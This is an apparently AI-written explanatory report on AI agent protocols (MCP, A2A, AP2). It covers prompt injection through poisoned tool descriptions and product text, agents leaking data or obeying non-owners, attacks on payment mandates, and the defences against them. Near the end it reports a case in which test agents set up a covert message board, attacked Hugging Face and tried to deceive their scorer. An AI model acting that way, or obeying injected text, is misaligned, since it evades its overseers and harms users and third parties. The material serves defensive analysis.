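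Finished applications can add protections that a framework lacks. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested the same poisoned tools on seven MCP clients, six of which ran the same model. The attacks succeeded on only some of the clients, so a model's score alone doesn't show how safe a product is.

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

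A2A gives the supplier's agent a reason to take strangers' requests seriously, since its job is to answer them. A2A also labels every message from a client agent `ROLE_USER`, as the bracket request showed. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) points out that agents often instruct each other through the same role that a human user has. Seven of the twelve models it tested followed the user's instruction in both of its tests. It didn't test agents instructing other agents, but a model that defers to whoever has the user role could also defer to an agent.

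The best-known evidence that agents trust each other too readily comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025), which tested whether 18 models would run malicious software. When a user asked directly, 17 did so at least once. When the request was hidden in a document, 15 did. When one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, all 18 models ran it.

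The result is weaker evidence of special trust than it seems. The number of vulnerable models differs by only one between requests from a user and requests from a peer agent. Each model also had up to 18 chances to fail and counted as vulnerable after one failure. A model with a 15% chance of failing in each of 18 independent runs would fail at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.85^18, or about 95%. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that nearly always obeys from one that usually refuses.

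The second agent had been set up to obey, since its only job was to carry out what the first agent sent. It also received the command without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document. It may have complied because the relay removed these warning signs, not because it trusted another agent. Either explanation is a problem for delegation chains. A more sceptical model would help with misplaced trust, while lost warning signs call for a record of where an instruction came from.

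Agents may also reveal more to other agents than to people. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confidential records and a request for information, and told them that the reader was either a person or an AI agent. In plain-text replies, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of cases when told the reader was a person and 94.8% when told it was an agent. These scenarios were meant to provoke leaks, and the rate in a set of ordinary scenarios was 12%.

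In JSON, the format that A2A messages commonly use, the average leak rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% for a person and 83.1% for an agent. But Claude leaked more to an agent than to a person (90.5% against 80.2%), while Llama 3.3 leaked less (59.9% against 69.4%), so a structured format doesn't reliably remove the difference. In another test, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the last two figures isn't statistically significant, so the technical setting may matter as much as the fact that the reader is an agent.

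Some earlier evidence conflicts with this. In the economic games of *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to humans than to agents.

The view that agents pay too little attention to who is asking has better support. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with requests that went beyond what the user had authorised. The models acted on 40.3% of requests that named a family or household member as the sender, and the share was similar for other senders. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no clear difference between an executive's order and a casual remark from a few people.

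Agents can also give weight to the wrong facts about each other. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied agents that distribute work among subordinate agents, one of which was risky. The risky one received work in 62.3% of tasks, and this rose to 77.7% when the model families displayed for the subordinates were reversed. An Agent Card displays facts that its owner chooses, so a client that responds to a well-known name could make the same mistake.

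An agent can use a genuine agreement to pressure another agent. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) set up a task in which one agent had agreed to help a second with a document. The second agent later asked for an action that the user hadn't approved. The first agent tried to take that action in 43.3% of cases when the request came without a reminder of the agreement, and in 96.7% when it came with one. Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so the figures may not apply to stronger models.

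The bracket order could go wrong in the same way if the supplier's agent wrote that the buyer had already agreed to a long-term partnership and should now approve a larger order.

### Text that spreads and text that stays

An injected instruction can spread beyond the agent that first reads it. The last test by Lupinacci and colleagues showed this for one step, from a document through one agent to another. In Shaikh and Montaruli's 120 tests of injection between agents, 16 attacks succeeded (13.3%), but the tests used single exchanges and barely covered delegation.

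A standard that makes it easy for agents to add contacts could turn a local problem into a wide one, even if each agent is no more likely to pass on a malicious instruction. Suppose each affected agent messages k new agents, and each of these passes the instruction on with probability p. One affected agent then leads to k × p more on average, and the instruction can keep spreading if that number is greater than 1. If p is 5%, an agent with ten contacts affects 0.5 others on average, so the instruction eventually stops spreading, but an agent with forty contacts affects two. These values of p and k are invented, and real networks are more complicated because agents share contacts and handle different tasks.

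Stored text can cause trouble long after it arrives. An instruction in the supplier's conversation history, like the false Osaka delivery address in the earlier example, could affect later orders.

An agent can mislead itself without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this by repeatedly adding an agent's log of its own actions to the history used to build its memory. The model that wrote the memory recorded 171 permissions based only on those log entries, compared with 4 in a control test. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the rate of legitimate actions fell 14.3 points below the control. A2A and MCP let agents keep histories but don't cause this error, which could affect any agent that stores what it reads.

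### Reported flaws and actual harm

Shaikh and Montaruli summarise two earlier discoveries. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Claude Desktop and the programming tool Cursor send out private data. A year later, OX Security identified 14 catalogued vulnerabilities in software that uses MCP. Some let an attacker run programs on another computer through the connection that MCP uses for local servers. Researchers made both discoveries, and Shaikh and Montaruli mention no victims in their summary.

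Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of an MCP software kit replied that protection against tools that change later should come from "host-side review of tool calls", meaning checks by the application that runs the agent. LangChain, the most widely used framework in the test, said its library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, treat MCP servers as something the user has chosen to trust, though deepset promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

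Each of these answers is defensible. A library that silently rewrote tool descriptions would cause errors of its own, and a user who installs a malicious program can't expect every other program to neutralise it. But together, these answers leave the manufacturer to vet the servers itself. That is realistic for a few servers from known partners, and much harder when agents discover new servers on their own.

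Shaikh and Montaruli's tests exposed only fake secrets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which people who were not the agents' owners asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, refusing only those that looked openly suspicious, and one gave a researcher an actual mailbox listing of 124 emails, with senders and subjects. The case shows that agents will disclose records to the wrong person, but the weakness lies in the agents' judgement, not in MCP or A2A.

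### What defences achieve and what they cost

Software can search tool descriptions for signs of an attack before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for encoded text, unusual length and phrases that resemble instructions. It caught 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Most of the attacks it missed used different wording, used another language or put the instruction outside the description.

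If attacks are rare, the false alarms would matter more than the percentage suggests. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tool descriptions are poisoned and the scanner performs as it did in the test. It would catch about 4 of them and flag roughly 720 harmless ones, so a person would have to review about 160 false alarms for every real attack it caught.

A language model can do the scanning instead. In a separate test with eight attacks and four models, Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. The attacks' average success rate fell from 80.6% to 41.2%. The researchers ran each version of an attack only once per condition, so the figures are approximate, and they didn't measure how much legitimate work the scanner would block.

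Part of that improvement may not carry over to the bracket order, because it came from checking the user's request, and an honest employee's request for 500 brackets would contain nothing for a scanner to find. Checking the request alone reduced the rate to 50.6%. Against an imitation server, it reduced the average from 90% to 20%, while checking the descriptions and replies didn't help at all. Checking descriptions and replies worked better against servers that changed their tools, where the average fell from 85% to 15%. No scanner stopped the attack on the network connection.

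A client can also pin a tool by storing a hash of its description when someone approves it and refusing to use the tool if the hash changes. This should stop a server from winning approval with a harmless description and replacing it later. It doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, or if the tool's behaviour changes but its description doesn't. Someone also has to review every legitimate change to a description. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning but didn't measure its effect.

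An approved registry, a list of servers that an organisation has checked, moves the decision earlier. It would keep most strangers away from the supplier's agent, but it would reduce the benefit of easy connections equally. Its value depends on the checks. A registry that confirms only who published a server would still admit a poisoned tool from an identifiable company, while testing every version would be slow and expensive. Companies can enforce the list at a gateway, which can also scan all traffic. But every message then passes through the gateway, so an attacker who takes it over gains more than by taking over any single agent.

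A more basic remedy would be to separate data from instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest a field that marks each piece of text as ordinary prose or as an instruction. But the server would fill in that field, so a malicious server could mislabel its text, and the model would still read it. A tool description is also useful only if it influences the model. Six of the nine harmless descriptions that the scanner flagged directed the model to a more suitable tool.

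Values are easier to separate from instructions than descriptions are. If the warehouse's reply can contain only a whole number of pieces and one of two permitted units, it has no room for a hidden instruction. The strict fields that prevent confusion between brackets and cartons also make injection harder, but they remove the free text that lets agents handle unusual requests.

Asking a person to confirm each action protects against any attack the person can recognise. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the request shows the action but not the description that led to it, so an employee may approve a file transfer that looks like part of the job. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each confirmation takes ten seconds, someone also spends over half an hour a day on approvals, and will probably read the requests less carefully as the day goes on. Requiring confirmation only for payments, deletions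 and messages to new recipients would keep the number manageable.

A fixed permission check applies even when no one is paying attention. In Boots's test environment, software outside the agent compares each requested action with what the user has allowed, so an agent persuaded to request a forbidden action still can't carry it out. The manufacturer could enforce its 5,000-dollar limit this way. A persuaded agent could still waste 4,800 dollars on unwanted cartons, but it couldn't spend 48,000.

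A framework with a low attack rate may also block useful work. AG2 looks like the safest framework in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, but that is because it failed to complete outgoing calls. The researchers didn't measure how well any of the set-ups performed ordinary tasks without an attack, so the failed calls may have stopped those tasks too.

### Are custom connectors safer?

Companies that went back to writing their own connectors could avoid attacks on MCP and A2A, but they would still be exposed to prompt injection. Lupinacci and colleagues built their agents with general-purpose toolkits and linked the two agents with their own code instead of a shared standard, and the malicious command still got through.

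One advantage of a custom connector is that the company's own developers write the tool descriptions, so an outsider can't poison them or change them without warning. Each connector also takes work to build, which limits how many outside systems an agent can reach and gives someone a reason to review each one.

Much else about custom connectors is unknown. Lotfi and colleagues describe them as ad hoc, with trust arrangements that developers negotiate by hand for each pair of systems. Researchers can download MCP software and attack it thousands of times, but they rarely see a private link between a manufacturer and its supplier. The long list of published MCP flaws is therefore partly a result of more people looking for them. Even for MCP, a survey by Anbiaee and colleagues found few evaluations based on actual attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's comparison doesn't show how MCP compares with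 custom connectors either, because their set-up without a framework also used MCP.

Shared software and custom software also fail differently. Suppose 100 companies need connecting software, and any piece of it has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If each company writes its own, about five will have a flaw on average, and the chance that all 100 are safe is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. An attacker has to find each flaw separately, and each company has to find and repair its own. If all 100 use the same software, the expected number of exposed companies is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none is exposed and a 5% chance that all are. An attacker who finds a flaw in the shared software can use it against all 100 companies, but a single repair protects every company that installs it.

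Shared software should also be less likely to have a flaw than code that only its author has read, which favours the standard. But someone has to repair the shared software, and the replies to Shaikh and Montaruli show that maintainers may see the problem as somebody else's. Flaws in a specification are even harder to deal with because, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, every compliant program inherits them and testing the programs won't reveal them.

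A manufacturer with three long-standing suppliers may well be safer with a narrow custom connector. One with hundreds of changing partners would have to maintain hundreds of connectors that nobody else examines, so a standard with pinned tools and regular updates looks better. A manufacturer can also use MCP but replace each server's tool descriptions with its own. This would keep poisoned descriptions away from the model, but the manufacturer's developers would have to rewrite the descriptions, and the tools' replies could still carry an injection.

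## Can stated intentions and signed commitments prevent conflict between agents?

Suppose the supplier has shipped 6,000 brackets, and both companies now know that the buyer meant single brackets and the supplier meant cartons. They have cleared up the misunderstanding, but they still have to decide who pays for it, and each wants the other to pay.

The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as competing sellers might to keep prices high. The carton mistake is close to miscoordination, since neither company wanted to send 6,000 brackets to a customer who needed 500. The argument over the bill is a conflict,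 and it can arise even if each agent serves its principal faithfully.

Clearer messages should reduce miscoordination. Whether they also reduce conflict depends on why the two sides can't agree.

### Why parties fight when settling would be cheaper

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would be better off agreeing on the same outcome beforehand and avoiding the losses of war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from reaching such an agreement. Fearon notes that economists analyse lawsuits the same way, so the argument also suits companies and their agents.

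Suppose two agents contest a resource worth 100, such as a disputed payment of 100,000 dollars. They can divide it between them or go to court, where the winner takes everything and each side pays costs of 10. If the first agent wins with probability p, going to court is worth the following to each side:

First agent: 100p − 10

Second agent: 100(1 − p) − 10

If both agents think the first has a 70% chance of winning, going to court is worth 60 to the first and 20 to the second. Any division that gives the first agent between 60 and 80 is at least as good for both as going to court. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs. The result assumes that the sides can divide the resource freely and that neither likes gambling for its own sake.

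The range shrinks if the agents disagree about who would win.

| First agent's estimate of its own chances | Second agent's estimate of its own chances | Least each will accept | Possible settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 60 and 20 | First agent gets 60 to 80 |
| 70% | 45% | 60 and 35 | First agent gets 60 to 65 |
| 70% | 60% | 60 and 50 | None, because the demands total 110 |

In this example, the agents can settle as long as their two estimates total no more than 120%, so they can be somewhat overconfident and still agree. The costs of going to court create that leeway. If automated legal services cut each side's costs from 10 to 2, the limit would fall to 104%, and the agents in the second row would go to court too. More disputes would end up in court, although each one would cost the agents less.

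Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Agents built on language models may also disagree because one of them reasons badly, and in that case sending it more information might not help.

### Why the other side may not believe a message

If the estimates of 70% and 60% rest on different documents, the agents could use a protocol to exchange the documents, revise their estimates and reach a settlement. But each agent gets a better deal if it seems stronger than it is, so each has a reason to exaggerate.

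Suppose both agents accept the estimates of 70% and 30%, but the first doesn't know whether a court case would cost the second 10 or 25. The second will settle for 20 if its costs are 10, and for 5 if they are 25. The first agent can safely demand 80. It can also demand 95, which the second will accept only if its costs are high. If the first agent thinks there is a 60% chance of that, the larger demand is worth slightly more on average:

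0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81

The first agent therefore demands 95 and accepts a 40% risk of going to court. It could ask the second agent about its costs, but the second would answer "10" whatever its actual costs, since it hopes to receive 20 instead of 5. The first agent learns nothing from the answer and makes the same demand.

Fearon proves a more general version of this for his model of bargaining. A statement that costs nothing to make doesn't change the other side's demand or the risk of war, provided that the other side doesn't choose its demand at random. He allows that such statements can matter in some other kinds of bargaining, and that parties that deal with each other repeatedly may have a reputation to protect. A manufacturer and a supplier who trade every week have more reason to be honest than two agents that have just found each other in a directory.

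His historical examples show that a message can fail even when nothing is wrong with it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government understood the warning and knew who had sent it, and it turned out to be true. But Germany's leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff, and their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

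Evidence that the other side can check is more useful than authentication, which would not have helped here. A buyer's agent could send the signed order that specifies single brackets, or a bank's attestation that the buyer has the money to go to court. This works for facts that a third party can confirm, but few outsiders could confirm the lowest price a supplier would accept. A party may also lose by revealing a fact. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia did about the strength of both armies, but it could have lost that advantage by showing Russia what it knew.

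A sender can also make a statement more believable by committing resources to it. States do this by mobilising troops, and an agent could do it by putting down a deposit that it loses if it backs out. The signal is convincing only if a weaker party would not want to send it. Fearon warns that such signals can't remove all risk of war and may increase it, since mobilising troops makes it harder to back down.

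Fearon's second explanation is that a party may expect the other to break the agreement later. A signed promise can help here if someone enforces it. Courts can usually force companies to keep their promises, but no court can do this to states. Even so, a Tokyo manufacturer might spend more on a lawsuit in São Paulo than the 4,000 dollars it hopes to recover, so its supplier's signature may give it less protection than it seems to.

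Firm commitments can also cause conflict. In the first row of the table, both agents would prefer a 70–30 split to going to court. If the first agent has irrevocably committed to accepting no less than 75, and the second no less than 30, they can't agree on any division. Hammond and colleagues list mistaken commitments, threats and extortion among the risks in this area and suggest research on limiting agents' power to commit themselves.

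### How AP2 records what a principal has authorised

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a practical attempt to convey a principal's intentions in a form that others can check. Google introduced it in 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The introduction on AP2's website describes the problem of how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user wants. AP2 addresses this with the mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised.

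The first version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two types, a Checkout Mandate that authorises the purchase and a Payment Mandate that authorises the payment. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning it covers one particular purchase.

If an employee of the manufacturer is present to approve the bracket order, it goes through the following steps under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

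1. The buying agent and the supplier agree on 500 brackets for 4,000 dollars. The supplier signs this checkout.
2. The buying agent prepares a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, which ties them to this order.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows both mandates to the employee, who approves them. Ordinary program code has to run this screen, not a language model.
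4. The buying agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment credential for this order.
5. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which checks the mandate and has its payment processor collect the money.
6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

If the agent will buy on its own, the employee signs open mandates in advance. These could limit the payment to 5,000 dollars and name the São Paulo supplier as the only permitted payee. They also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the buying agent finds an offer, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones.

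The supplier can then verify that the approval comes from a key it trusts, either directly or through the open mandate, that the hash matches the checkout the supplier signed, and that the order respects any limits in the open Checkout Mandate. The credential provider checks the payment limits, so the supplier doesn't have to learn that the manufacturer would have paid up to 5,000 dollars. A supplier that knew this limit could raise its price to match.

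The credential provider would reject the $48,000 carton order, but it would not reject a misread order that stays within the limit. Someone checking the mandates cannot tell whether their limits match what the principal wanted.

The supplier also can't see whether the agent has shown the same open mandate to a competitor. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent's cooperation, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider is better placed to notice repeated use, at least if all payments go through it.

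AP2's mandates resemble the public commitments that Singh proposed, because an outsider can check them. The signed checkout, mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide how disputes are resolved. It also doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another, so it can't record authority along a delegation chain.

### Tests of AP2

Researchers have tested whether a dishonest merchant can influence an agent before anyone signs. In the earliest of these tests, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's first version and asked it for basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all 10 trials. A separate attack by a malicious user exposed another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The study shows that these attacks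 are possible, but it used one model and one shopping request, so it gives little evidence of how often they would succeed elsewhere.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran larger tests on the published code of version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and put the attacks in the merchant's product descriptions.

| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Success rate | Trials |
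|---|---|---|---|
| On the credentials | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| On the cart | Makes the agent add an item, change a price or pay someone else | 56% | 50 |
| On the choice | Falsely claims, for example, that a dearer product has replaced the cheaper one | 73.3% | 90 |

The first two attacks ran on the small Gemini model that AP2's sample agent uses by default, and the third on its successor. On the older model, the third attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time. The researchers improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds. In the first round, they succeeded 32% and 14% of the time, so the final figures apply to an attacker who keeps refining the wording.

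The third attack is closest to Fearon's problem, because the merchant loses nothing by making the claim and benefits if the shopping agent accepts it. Fearon's rational states ignore such claims, but many shopping agents accepted them. The attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models and was 41.1% for GPT-5.5. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which sometimes checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available or suggested a third product.

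The agent's response also depended on where it encountered the claim. Google's consumer assistant rejected the most effective version in all 8 trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of the 12 trials in which the page lacked the claim.

AP2's version with a person present still requires someone to approve the cart. Louck and colleagues measured the agents' behavior but not whether real shoppers would notice the attacks, so fewer attacks on the cart or the choice might end in a purchase than their results suggest. A shopper could spot an unwanted item or a changed price. The third attack is harder to notice because the cart contains a real product at its listed price. Approving the cart doesn't help against the first attack because the agent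 looks up payment methods before a cart exists.

Limits in the mandates stop some attacks. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's checks to carts that attacks had altered. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 carts that redirected the payment, and a price ceiling set at the requested amount rejected all 534 with an inflated price. However, 597 carts with an extra item but an unchanged total passed both limits. The sample agent for autonomous purchases sets such limits, but the one for purchases with a person present does not.

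The researchers propose comparing each cart with the products the agent was shown, which would catch the extra items. This check found nothing wrong with 68 test carts from the attack on the agent's choice, because they matched the shop's listing. The researchers therefore suggest asking the user before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. In the test, this rule required a question for all 68 carts, but also for all 16 legitimate requests that asked for a more expensive product without stating a budget. It required none for the 8 legitimate requests that stated a budget, because it treats a budget as approval. If a user states a generous budget, a merchant could therefore steer the agent to a more expensive product without the user being asked.

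The protocol's vendor accepted the credential attack as a moderate-severity bug and has assigned an engineer to it. The other reported findings were still under review when the paper appeared.

An attacker can also influence the limits themselves. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrate this with a user who wants a camera for at most 50 dollars:

1. An update to the shopping agent's instructions lets it accept a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
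2. The merchant claims that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorization for up to 80 dollars. Its pricing tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and names no payee.
3. The agent turns this into an open mandate with a limit of 80 dollars and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The confirmation screen presents the higher limit as a reserve for the checkout, and the user approves it.
5. The merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

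Every signature is valid, and the payment stays within the limit the user approved. The attack works only if the instruction is badly changed, the merchant is dishonest and the user is inattentive, so it is less likely to succeed than one that needs only a sentence in a product description. A fixed rule outside the language model could prevent the attack by rejecting any limit above the amount the user originally stated.

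Aviv and colleagues catalogue 48 threats to AP2 and rate 8 of them high risk in at least one of the five system designs they consider. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system of their own. Their ratings rank the threats but don't estimate how often these attacks happen.

### When agents cooperate against others

Better communication can also help agents act together at someone else's expense. Suppose three suppliers could each sell the manufacturer 500 brackets for 3,500 dollars, but their agents agree to quote at least 4,000. A shared protocol would make this agreement easier to reach, and exchanging signed quotes would let each supplier check that the others were keeping to it. Signatures would help the suppliers enforce a cartel just as they help honest companies hold each other to a promise, though a competition authority that obtained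 the quotes could use them as evidence.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The case shows how far agents can cooperate when nobody has planned for it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

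OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately. Faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, some noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, a service from which they all installed software. One agent then started a message board there, and others found it.

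About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about 10% of assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the group useful information, and together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

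These figures are approximate. To analyse the records, METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and a small part of the communication is missing from its data.

The case differs from the bracket order because one developer ran all the agents, and those with impossible tasks wanted the same thing, so they had little to bargain over. The case therefore isn't evidence that agents of rival companies would cooperate as readily. It fits Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion only loosely, since the agents were not competitors in a market.

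The agents also communicated without an interoperability standard such as A2A. They posted messages by creating folders in Artifactory's cache, which required only permission to install software. In one example METR reproduces, the folder's name contains the message type, addressee and sender, much like the fields of a designed protocol. Artifactory was not built to stop its users from communicating, so a company that wants to isolate its agents has to check every service they share, including those nobody thinks of as a way to send messages.
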